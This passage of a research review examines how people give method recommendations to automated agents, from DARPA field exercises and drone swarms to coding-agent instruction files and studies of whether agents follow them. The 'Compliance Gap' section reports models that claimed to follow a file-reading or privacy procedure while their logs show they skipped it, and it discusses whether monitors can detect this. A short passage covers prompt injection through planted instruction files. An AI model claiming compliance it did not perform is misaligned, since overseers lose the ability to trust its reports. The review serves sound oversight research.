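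This method accounts only for the current work. If the only person who can repair a water main is also needed for a minor repair now, the software may keep her on the minor repair while a more valuable job waits. Maheswaran and colleagues recognised this weakness and wanted faster ways to plan ahead.

After STaC has assigned people to a goal, separate planners decide who does each task. The tablets then show instructions of the form "do this task at this location".

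### The results

The STaC team beat the radio team in all three exercises, and the third team scored below the radio team each time. Maheswaran and colleagues also ran simulations with the same injuries, damage and disruptions, using average task times from the exercises. When they simulated the strategies the STaC team had used, the scores came within 4% of the real ones.

One change replaced the original strategies with simpler ones, which opened zero, one or two clinics and split the team into one, two or four permanent subteams. Each subteam did everything at a site before moving on. The other change kept the original strategies but replaced the planners for individual tasks with crude substitutes, which picked repairs at random and never waited for a second person to help load a critical casualty.

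| Exercise | STaC's lead over radio in the field | Simple strategies (simulated) | Crude task planners (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | Some beat radio | Still beat radio |
| 2 | 26% | Some beat radio | Still beat radio |
| 3 | 24% | None beat radio | Much lower score |

All the simple strategies did worse than the ones the STaC team used in the field, though those that made more use of subteams and regrouping generally did better than the rest. A poor strategy hurt performance more in the third exercise, which put more emphasis on rescues, because teams that cleared one site completely before visiting the next missed the deadlines for rescuing injured people elsewhere.

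### What produced the lead

The STaC team's strategy, its software and its tablets could each have contributed to the 24–26% lead, and the exercises don't separate them.

Quick, reliable assignment of people seems to have mattered in the first two exercises, because some crude strategies beat the radio team in simulations where the software carried them out. Maheswaran and colleagues believed that the radio team's strategies were more sophisticated, so the problem was probably in carrying them out. But they learned about those strategies only from informal conversations, since the radio team didn't have to write anything down. They were also comparing a simulated team with a real one. The 4% margin comes from strategies that people had carried out, and the error could be larger for the others.

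The quality of the strategy also mattered, and the STaC team may have had an advantage before the exercise began. It could test its strategies in 20-minute simulations and use visualisations to see how they would unfold. Maheswaran and colleagues found these tools necessary because the threads are easy to understand individually, but their combined effect is hard to predict. They don't report that the radio team had similar help.

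Tablets alone can't explain the lead, since the third team had them and still lost to the radio team. But they may have helped in combination with STaC. GPS reports a person's position without a radio call, and a written instruction is harder to miss than a spoken one. A fourth team with tablets that only showed a shared map would have helped measure the tablets' contribution. Measuring it would also have required the radio and STaC teams to follow the same strategy.

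There is also no comparison of STaC with and without a human strategy. Maheswaran and colleagues tried to have existing planners solve the exercises alone. Even after they revealed all the injuries and damage in advance and removed the disruptions, only two of the planners could handle as many as five sites. The human strategy therefore did more than select among plans that the software could have found unaided. These exercises show that people and software can do well when people supply the overall division of work, but they don't measure how much advice helps an agent that can already manage alone.

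The field agents were also people. Software chose their tasks, but they could interpret a confusing situation, walk around an obstacle or phone someone when an instruction made no sense. They didn't have to make real repairs, because they called the evaluators to learn whether a repair had succeeded. An autonomous truck with the same instructions would have to handle these problems and make the repairs itself, and a good assignment would accomplish little if the truck got stuck on the way.

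The STaC team also couldn't revise its strategy in the software once the exercise had started. Its commanders could watch the strategy unfold, but sending a changed version to the tablets was left for future work. So the exercises tested a strategy that people stated in advance, and any lead it produced did not depend on recommendations made during the exercise.

### One commander and a swarm

Another DARPA programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), held its final field exercise in November 2021 at a mock town that the US Army uses for training at Fort Campbell. Small drones and ground robots searched for printed tags that stood for bombs, hostile people and useful information. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one of the swarms.

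The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, saw the vehicles on a three-dimensional model of the town, and gave them "tactics", such as surveying a building. Brown and Adams (2023) explain in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that this survey required four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander could name the drones or let a program called the dispatcher choose the nearest free ones with suitable cameras. Each drone then planned its own route. Before each shift, the team also prepared a mission plan with groups of tactics that the commander could start in stages.

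In an Oregon State University article, Adams compared this to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. As with the plays in RoboFlag, the commander's choice of method is final. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a looser form of guidance, which its researchers tried in an earlier OFFSET exercise. A user marked regions of interest on a tablet, and the vehicles coordinated among themselves to spend more time there. This is closer to a strategy preference, since the user influences where the swarm looks without assigning any vehicle a task. The researchers still planned to test how much mental effort it would save.

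### How many vehicles one person commanded

The team that Adams and colleagues studied had hoped to bring 250 vehicles. It had 183, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 drones, and never deployed them all at once. It also added virtual vehicles, which the commander handled in the same way as real ones. For two of the shifts, Adams and colleagues report how many different vehicles the commanders deployed:

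| Shift | Real vehicles ready | Virtual vehicles | Different vehicles deployed | Commanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 91 | 0 | 74 | 1 |
| 16 November, afterwards | 91 | 30 | 103 | 1 |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 | 50 | 110 | 2 |

So the "100 robots" in the paper's title include virtual ones. At least 73 of the 103 must have been real, still far more than the eight in RoboFlag. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, from a rival team in the programme at Northrop Grumman, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

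The commander was the only person directing the swarm through the interface, except on the afternoon of 18 November, but a team member sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue. Other people changed the drones' batteries, watched for safety and ran the dispatcher's computer.

### Workload

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. On a scale from 0 to 100, they counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were that high. They report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Because of rain, the team ran some shifts in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. Without the estimates from those shifts, the share is 2.9%.

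Some periods were more difficult than the average. On 16 November, visitors came to watch, and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload.

The exact percentages may be inaccurate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a constant value for visual workload, the average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Watching a swarm is mainly visual, and a constant can't show when there is too much to see. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Stress, however, raises heart rate and breathing, which probably made some estimates of physical effort too high. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newcomer would probably find it harder.

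### What went wrong

The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while the commander was trying to assign tactics to about 30 virtual vehicles and the communications network kept failing. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 virtual vehicles at work, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. Technical failures seem to have been harder to handle than the number of vehicles.

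Network problems lasted for the first hour and a half of that shift, and the interface crashed once. When the real drones launched, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, some drones of an older model began to fall out of the sky. The interface had stopped showing the vehicles' positions, and the commander first tried to recall that model about six minutes after the launch. The wind may have tilted the drones beyond their limits, though the team also considered a fault in the drones' settings or hardware.

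Vehicles also blocked each other. Their GPS positions could be wrong by up to five metres, and they all left from the same small area. A blocked drone had to hover while it looked for another route, which drained a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. If it stayed blocked, the commander could nudge it upwards or give it a new destination. In the last shift, the commander wanted five drones to tackle one target together, but only one took off.

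Adams and colleagues conclude that a single person can command such a swarm, and that the commanders completed their missions. But they measured workload and had no comparison condition, such as a commander who directed vehicles individually throughout, so we can't tell from the exercise how much the tactics improved the results.

Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload, and one described it as tedious and error-prone. The dispatcher could normally choose for them, but it didn't distinguish between real and virtual drones. When people were standing in the launch area, a commander had to pick out virtual drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near those people. That commander named this as one of two situations that caused overload. In the other, which the commander described as "flying blind", the team kept assigning tasks even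 though position reports were arriving at least half a minute late.

The prepared mission plans took little effort to run, but the commander couldn't change them through the interface when the swarm found something unexpected. The commander could respond only by issuing new tactics, at a time when there was already more to watch.

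## How deployed language-model agents receive and rank recommendations

The swarm's commanders picked from tactics that programmers had prepared, whereas a software developer supervising a coding agent can write recommendations in ordinary sentences and put the standing ones in a project instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Researchers can read a harness's source code to see how it handles those sentences before they reach the model.

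### From file to context

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven systems as they stood in July 2026. (For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they worked from a circulated copy of the source.) The usual procedure is simple. The harness looks for files with particular names in the user's settings and the project's folders, merges them or picks one, and adds the text to the model's context. Seven of the systems do this as follows:

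| Harness | Files it looks for | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md in managed, user and project scopes | Adds them all, without duplicates |
| Codex | AGENTS.md in each folder from the project's top folder down to the working folder | Joins them in that order |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md in global, extension and project scopes | Merges them if the user trusts the folder, and adds subfolder files later |
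| Mistral Vibe | AGENTS.md in user and project scopes | Adds a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder |
| OpenCode | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or CONTEXT.md | Uses the first filename it finds, and adds subfolder files as Mistral Vibe does |
| Hermes | Its own file, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules | Uses the first it finds, and attaches subfolder files to the results of tool calls |
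| OpenHands | AGENTS.md and .cursorrules | Treats a subfolder's file as rules for that subfolder |

These details can determine whether a recommendation reaches the agent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports that 26.3% of 22,854 popular, recently active GitHub projects had AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both in their top folder. Both files were present in 2,388 projects. In most of these, one file just pointed to the other, but in 598 each file had its own content. In such a project, Hermes would load AGENTS.md and skip CLAUDE.md. Claude Code read only CLAUDE.md until 18 September 2026, when Anthropic added support for AGENTS.md. Two agents could therefore work on the same code under different standing preferences without the developer realising.

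A recommendation can also arrive late. Suppose a file in the payments folder recommends changing the tests before the code. Under Mistral Vibe, the agent receives this advice only when it reads something in that folder, and by then it may already have decided how to approach the task.

An agent can lose recommendations that a developer types into the conversation. Seven of the eleven harnesses have a language model summarise the earlier part of the conversation once it passes a set length, which in some is about half of what the context can hold. An earlier preference then survives only if the summary includes it or the harness keeps the original message. Mistral Vibe keeps the user's earlier messages alongside the summary. OpenCode keeps the last two user turns word for word and has the summariser sort the rest under headings such as "Objective" and "Important Details". Myers and Morley's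 rules didn't have this problem because the program stored them separately from the record of what the agent had done.

### Position instead of weight

Suppose the file in a project's top folder recommends running all the tests before every commit (a saved set of changes), but the file in the payments folder recommends running only the payments tests because the full set takes forty minutes. An agent working in the payments folder then has two conflicting standing preferences.

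In TIGER, the instruction with the higher weight would prevail, and in KAoS, the one with the higher priority. Codex puts both instructions into the context, with the one from the payments folder last. Barbaste and colleagues point out that "precedence" here refers only to position. The merging code doesn't delete the general instruction or attach a number to either one, so the model has to resolve the conflict. Developers could add a sentence telling the model to prefer the more specific file, but the model would have to interpret that sentence too.

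An advantage of text is that it can include a reason, which a weight can't express. A sensible reader of the payments file would see that its reason applies only to the payments folder. Text can also contain the "as much as possible" that Kim and colleagues' experimenters lost when they translated strategies into PDDL. But unlike a supervisor of TIGER, the developer can't calculate the outcome in advance, and the same pair of sentences might produce different behaviour after a model update.

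A supervisor can try to give a recommendation more weight by emphasizing it. One instruction file in a study of such files puts a rule about writing and running tests under a heading that begins with "CRITICAL". In Zarzycki's census, 80.9% of projects with instruction files marked at least one rule as mandatory, though plain imperatives were more common. Zarzycki considers it an open question whether emphasis changes what agents do. If most of a file is in capitals, the capitals can hardly help the model rank the rules.

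### Limits that the harness enforces

Harnesses themselves compute which permission rules take precedence. In Codex, a user can write rules that allow a command, forbid it, or require approval for it, and the harness applies them to the commands the model proposes. OpenCode arranges its permission rules in layers, from the built-in defaults to the rules for the current session, and the last rule that matches a tool call applies. The program enforces this order, so the model can't get it wrong, as it could with Codex's similarly ordered instruction files.

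How strongly an instruction constrains the agent can therefore depend on where the developer puts it. If she writes "don't push to the main branch" in AGENTS.md, the model may overlook it or treat the current case as an exception. If she writes a matching permission rule, the harness blocks the command, much as KAoS blocks forbidden actions from outside the agent. Hermes also blocks a short list of commands, such as wiping a disk, even when the user has switched off approvals.

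Permission rules cover only what a program can recognise in a tool call. They can block a particular command, but they can't express a preference for small changes or for understanding a bug before fixing it. Hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at set moments, are a partial exception. In Mistral Vibe, a hook can rewrite a tool call before the call runs, so a developer could use one to replace one package manager with another. That works for a mechanical choice between two tools, but most advice about strategy has to stay in the text.

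### What developers write

For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 GitHub projects that already used coding agents. Two people sorted the contents of a sample of 332 files into 16 topics, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows six of the most common topics, each with an example from the study. The last column uses this report's distinctions between facts, methods, results and prohibitions.

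| Topic | Share of files | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | Don't use CSS selectors to find elements on a page | Prohibition |
| Implementation details | 70.8% | Name functions in lower case with underscores | Form of the result |
| Architecture | 68.1% | The project is a workspace with several packages | Fact |
| Development process | 65.1% | Run the formatter, type checker and tests before pushing | Method |
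| Build and run | 63.0% | This command makes the production version | Fact |
| System overview | 59.0% | Brightroom is an image-editing library | Fact |

Security appeared in 14.8% of the files and performance in 14.5%. Only 24.1% discussed the agent's own role or how it should behave.

A section on one topic can contain both facts and rules, so topics don't show how much of a file is advice. One project's architecture section, for example, describes where the shared business logic is and requires new logic to go there. Zarzycki instead classified individual statements, using language models to split the files in his census into 341,852 statements and label them. In an average project, 52.6% of statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. Prohibitions made up 15.8% of the directives, the statements that require,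 recommend, permit or forbid something. When Zarzycki labelled 60 statements himself, he agreed with the models on 82–83% of the choices between rule and description, but on only 43–50% of the topics. His figures for rules and descriptions are therefore more reliable than his figures for topics, though a check of 60 statements by one person is small.

Many of these rules specify the result rather than the strategy for reaching it. A naming rule, for example, applies to the code the agent hands over, which the agent could produce in many ways. Workflow rules are closer to strategy preferences, and 85.4% of the projects had at least one. About half had a rule that the agent should verify its work before calling it finished. Process instructions are therefore common, but these figures only count projects with at least one such rule, so they don't show how much of a typical file concerns method.

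Some rules tell an agent things it couldn't work out from the task, however skilled it is at programming. For example, among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5% require it.

For other rules the reason matters, but 74.0% of the directives in Zarzycki's sample came without one. An agent that reads "don't use the new database library" can't tell whether the library had a bug last spring that has since been fixed or the maintainer dislikes it. The relief agent had the same difficulty with the helicopter rule and the open coast road, but it could have radioed its supervisor, while the maintainer who wrote the library rule may have left the project.

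Some of the instructions an agent receives may have no human author. A third of the instruction sets in the census showed signs of a generator, a tool, shared text or a commit marked as the work of an AI. Next.js, a framework for building websites, inserts its own block of text into some projects' files. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands instructs its model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md. A later agent receives all of this in the same form as the developer's own advice. These signs don't prove that nobody reviewed the text, and people or tools later edited about four fifths of the instruction sets. But the agent can't assume that every line reflects what its supervisor wants.

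The files also tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later edits, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 66 added instructions and only 19 deleted any. A developer who adds a rule each time an agent does something she dislikes could easily end up with two that conflict, and the merging process would not warn her.

### Whose instruction counts for more

Companies that train models also publish rules about which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a "chain of command". According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, which covers an earlier version, platform-level rules come first, then instructions from developers (those who build products on the model), then those from users.

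Suppose a company builds a coding assistant and instructs it to use the company's own test runner, but an employee asks it to use a different one. Under the chain of command, the company's instruction prevails, even if the employee asks three times and knows more about the code. This fixed ordering resembles KAoS's priorities more than Myers and Morley's weights. But KAoS enforces its ordering in software, whereas OpenAI trains its models to follow the chain, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 document that its production models didn't yet fully reflect it.

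The ranking of platform, developer and user doesn't resolve every disagreement about method. If the company has no view on test runners and the model rates the employee's choice as poor, the conflict is between a user and the model, which the ranking doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* does exclude one ground for overriding her. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", so a model shouldn't reject her method on the grounds that another would be better for the world. More commonly, the model predicts that a different method would serve her own aim better. In that case, which Milli and colleagues analysed, an agent does better to disobey only if it understands everything she cares about.

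A model can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In Myers and Morley's terms, this turns a decision about method into a consultation. Asking helps when the user has stated no preference or an unclear one. But a recommendation such as "rewrite the whole module" can be clear and still be a bad idea, and an agent that asks only about ambiguity would follow it.

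It's also uncertain where a project instruction file belongs in the chain. The maintainer who wrote it may be neither the company that built the coding agent nor the person using it today. In a project downloaded from the internet, the author might even be an attacker who has planted instructions in the text, a technique called prompt injection. The harnesses handle this risk very differently:

- Hermes scans each instruction file for suspicious patterns and blocks the whole file if it finds one.
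- OpenHands marks text from the project as untrusted before passing it to the model.
- Gemini CLI merges instruction files only from folders that the user has chosen to trust.
- Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, loads the files regardless, and its documentation describes this kind of attack as impossible to prevent.

Each choice can keep an honest supervisor's recommendations from being followed. If Hermes wrongly flags one line as an attack, it drops every recommendation in the file. Marking text as untrusted keeps the recommendations but could make a model less likely to follow them.

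### How often people step in

Instruction files contain the preferences people thought of in advance, and the rest come up during the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in two popular coding tools. The study found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine their requests as they go.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often users correct an agent, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. They pushed back after 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed.

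Interruptions are probably rarer because most turns are short. The median turn in these sessions took about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than 90 seconds. A user who dislikes the agent's approach can usually wait for it to finish. But one turn in a thousand took 55 minutes or more, and waiting that long could waste a lot of work.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code use show that interruptions rise with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation, which is plausible, is that beginners check every step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see it going wrong. Anthropic also notes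 that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction however they supervised the agent.

The two sources differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted, which Baumann and colleagues found surprising. The *SWE-chat* users were early adopters working on public code, and their logs run to September 2026, whereas Anthropic's data cover late 2025 and early 2026. The models and the harness changed in between, so either population or timing could explain the difference. Neither result reliably predicts how often an agent will ask for clarification in an ordinary company.

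Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions by their apparent reason. The largest group, at 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. The largest group must contain many strategy preferences, but it also contains plain facts, such as where a file is, and about a third of the interruptions fall outside the published categories. We therefore can't use these figures to measure how often people interrupt to recommend a method.

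*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, reports that they intervene mainly when an agent departs from what they meant, the scope of the task or the direction they wanted. They would like agents to check in at much the same points. For example, respondents who had stepped in because the agent went beyond the request more often wanted it to stop when it departed from the original plan. The agent would then have to refer its own changes of strategy to the supervisor, which only works if she is available to answer.

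### Whether stepping in helped

Logs are poorly suited to showing whether these corrections improve the work. People interrupt when they think something is going wrong, so sessions with interruptions would tend to look worse than others even if every interruption helped.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session, then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions themselves. In one of the most common patterns, the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. A simple comparison of ratings would count these interruptions as harmful. But some of those users may have stopped an agent that was about to waste an hour, and the logs don't show what the agent would have done next.

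Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less may have improved the results, or a more capable agent may have needed less correction.

Silence is also ambiguous, because a user who never objects to the agent's method may approve of it or may never have seen it. When an agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65% of its output ended up in a commit, compared with 56% when the user and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate may mean that the agent came closer to what those users wanted, or that they reviewed its work less carefully.

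To measure the effect of an interruption, researchers would need to restart the same task from the same point, send the user's message in some runs and withhold it in others, and compare the results.

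## Controlled tests of whether agents follow standing instructions about method

Standing instructions are easier to test this way than interruptions, because a researcher only has to delete the project instruction file and rerun the task.

Controlled tests can check whether the agent used the method in the instruction and whether using it improved the result. A record of the agent's tool calls can often answer the first question. An agent might always obey "manage packages with uv" (uv is a tool for installing Python packages and running code) and fix no more bugs than before, or it might ignore the instruction and fix the bug anyway. A supervisor who recommends uv because she expects better results needs the agent to use it and the results to improve, while one whose company simply requires uv only needs the agent to use it.

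### Whether instruction files help agents finish the task

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, tested four coding agents on two sets of Python tasks. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

The first set, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from real issues in popular projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so each agent generated one with its recommended setup command. The researchers built the second set, CTXBENCH, from 12 less popular projects whose developers had added instruction files themselves. It has 138 tasks, and the agents attempted them with no file, with a generated file and with the developers' file. An agent succeeded if its changes passed all the tests for the task. The table shows the average change across the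 four agents, compared with having no file:

| Tasks | Instruction file | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| CTXBENCH | Generated | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| CTXBENCH | Developers' | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success rate compared with no file is statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), and every agent except Claude Code solved more tasks with them than with no file. The cost of running the model rose in every case. With Claude Code, the developers' files raised it from $1.15 to $1.30 per task.

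These results make a large benefit unlikely, but a gain of a few percentage points is still possible, since each agent attempted each task only once under each condition. Models also handle Python well, and Gloaguen and colleagues point out that files might help more with rarer languages and tools. Success here means only that the code passes tests, and many rules that developers write, such as naming conventions, don't affect that.

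Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not appear to help agents find the right code. The researchers counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and the instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce this number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

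Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared two newer agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on tasks from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each task three times with no instructions, three times with the project's AGENTS.md in the prompt, and three times with a folder of notes to consult when it chose. (For two of the projects the notes were far longer than AGENTS.md, so that condition changed the content as well as the delivery.) The agents passed this often:

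| Instructions | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

With AGENTS.md added, Claude Code passed one more run and Codex passed one fewer. But the sample was far too small to detect a modest effect. In Khatri's own simulations, a study with 17 tasks detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would require about 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the tasks were also uninformative, because an agent either always passed or always failed them, whatever its instructions. The study is therefore consistent with Gloaguen and colleagues' result but adds little evidence for it.

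Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more useful. In one task, the code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri classes this as a lack of skill, since AGENTS.md held no fact that would have helped. It was also a choice between two strategies, and a supervisor who knew about the task could have recommended the right one in a sentence. A file that covers a whole project is unlikely to include such a specific recommendation.

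### Whether agents used the recommended methods

Gloaguen and colleagues' records of tool calls show that agents didn't ignore the files, even though success rates were flat. Agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. This difference may arise partly because the projects that mention uv are the ones that already use it. However, agents also used such tools more often with an instruction file than without one, so the files themselves seem to have had an effect.

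With the files, agents also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project, which helps explain the higher cost. This extra work apparently followed the instructions, but it didn't lead to many more correct fixes, perhaps because the agents could already solve some tasks without it and still lacked the skill for the rest.

Khatri found a case in which following advice may have saved time. The AGENTS.md file for one project, opshin, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. That fell to 2.44 with the file in the prompt and 1.67 with the notes, and the average attempt shortened from about 45 minutes to 34. The warning states a fact rather than a method, and the agent apparently inferred that it should run only the relevant tests. But Khatri noticed the pattern only after looking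 through the results, and it comes from a handful of tasks, isn't statistically significant, and doesn't appear with Codex.

### Fifty files and a shortcut

Running fewer slow tests saves an agent work, but *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied process instructions that add work, in 2,031 sessions with language models. In the main task, a model was told to check 50 files by opening each one with a reading tool, although it also had a batch tool that could process them all in one call.

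Shin measured compliance from the tool-call log, which the harness records whether or not the model mentions a call in its reply. The basic measure is the number of files that the model opened individually, divided by the total. Shin also checked whether the model's reply claimed that it was following the instruction, and defined

compliance gap = share of sessions with a claim to follow the method − share in which the log shows that the model followed it

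A model that openly refuses has a gap of zero, as does one that agrees and then obeys. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest possible gap under the default wording, because it agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but used the batch tool instead each time. The other five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B. None of the six opened any files individually in their 60 default sessions.

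Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", and a model that received only those words would break no instruction by using a batch tool. The models' agreement suggests that they were also given the procedure, though perhaps not very forcefully. Compliance was much higher with other wordings. Averaged over the six models, it was about 60% when the prompt invoked a senior auditor, 75% when it mentioned a deadline, and 65% when it explicitly forbade batch reading. But the models varied widely. Under the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4 complied fully and GPT-4o not at all.

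In another experiment, Shin removed the batch tools. Average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini reached 100%, but Llama reached only 24%. Llama no longer had a shortcut, so it presumably left most of the files unopened. A single corrective message was even more effective, restoring compliance in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it.

Compliance also depended on the kind of procedure:

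| Task | Required method | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| File reading | Read each file individually | 0% |
| Privacy | Scan for personal data, mask it, then analyse | 4% |
| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Interleaved reporting | Read a file, report on it, then go to the next | 63% |
| Audit trail | Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

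Shin attributes the results to developers training these models on human preferences between pieces of text. Recording reasons makes a text look better, so training rewards it, but opening files one at a time leaves no visible trace. The pattern in the table fits this explanation, though Shin didn't compare models trained with different rewards, and the tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much work they take.

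Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable under such training. The first part shows that if the reward depends only on the text, a model that follows the procedure and one that doesn't can earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favor following it. To conclude that models will promise one thing and do another, Shin adds the premise that training rewards promises while models drift towards whatever takes less effort. This premise may well be true, but it's empirical, and the models' near-perfect compliance on audit trails shows that the outcome depends on the task.

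The zero is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents disobey in general. Shin worked alone, and newer models have replaced all six that the study tested. The file-reading task also offered the model an easy shortcut, so it is good for exposing disobedience but not for measuring how common it is. The privacy task is harder to dismiss, because it offered no batch tool and the models still skipped the required sequence in nearly every session.

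### Whether a reader could tell from the text

A supervisor who reads only the agent's final report might not notice any of this. Shin makes a much stronger claim, that no person or program can reliably detect the gap from text alone, however good they become at reading it. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let B be what the agent did, Y the text it wrote, and f(Y) a reader's verdict. Because the reader sees only the text,

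I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

I(B; Y), the mutual information between behaviour and text, measures how much the text reduces our uncertainty about what the agent did. Under the theorem, analysing a text can't add information that the text lacks, but the text may still carry some information about behaviour.

Suppose agents are instructed to read files individually and do so in half of all sessions. When they follow the instruction, 80% of their reports mention an odd detail buried in one of the files. When they don't, only 20% mention it. A reader who sees the detail can then be 80% sure that the agent read the files individually. On average, a reader can get at most 0.28 bits of information from whether a report mentions the detail, and certainty would take 1 bit.

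To conclude that detection is impossible, Shin defines the gap as what remains of the behaviour after the best prediction from the text, B − E[B | Y], and then assumes that this remainder is statistically independent of the text. In the example, if compliance counts as 1 and non-compliance as 0, the best prediction from a report with the detail is 0.8, so the remainder is 0.2 or −0.8. The best prediction from a report without it is 0.2, so the remainder is 0.8 or −0.2. The possible remainders depend on the text, which breaks the assumption. For any yes-or-no question like this, the assumption holds only if the text is useless as evidence or reveals the answer completely. Shin has therefore assumed most of what the theorem is meant to prove.

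The detection experiment is also less decisive than it looks. Nine people without special expertise read 29 session transcripts and sorted them into genuine, partial and false compliance. They agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 compliant sessions. Random guesses would probably have got a few of these right, so the raters seem to have been too suspicious.

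Six language models averaged between 40% and 53% on the same sessions, with a best score of 60%. These scores are weak evidence about whether the text carried any information. The averages are above the 33% chance rate that Shin uses for comparison, but if 15 of the 29 sessions belonged in the "genuine" category, a judge that always answered "genuine" would score 52%.

Checking logs is still useful in practice, because a program can count tool calls to determine whether the agent opened 50 files. But a log can show only that an agent opened a file, not whether the contents influenced its conclusion. An agent may also follow an instruction such as "consider three designs before choosing one" without making any tool calls.

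### Why the two studies differ

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed instructions, and Shin found that by default they didn't. The models may explain some of the difference, since GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 are newer than GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. But the two studies also tested very different instructions. An agent that needs a Python package has to use some tool to install it, so using the recommended one takes no extra effort, and it may even be the only one that works properly in that project. Reading 50 files individually takes 50 calls instead of one, and the final report could look much the same.

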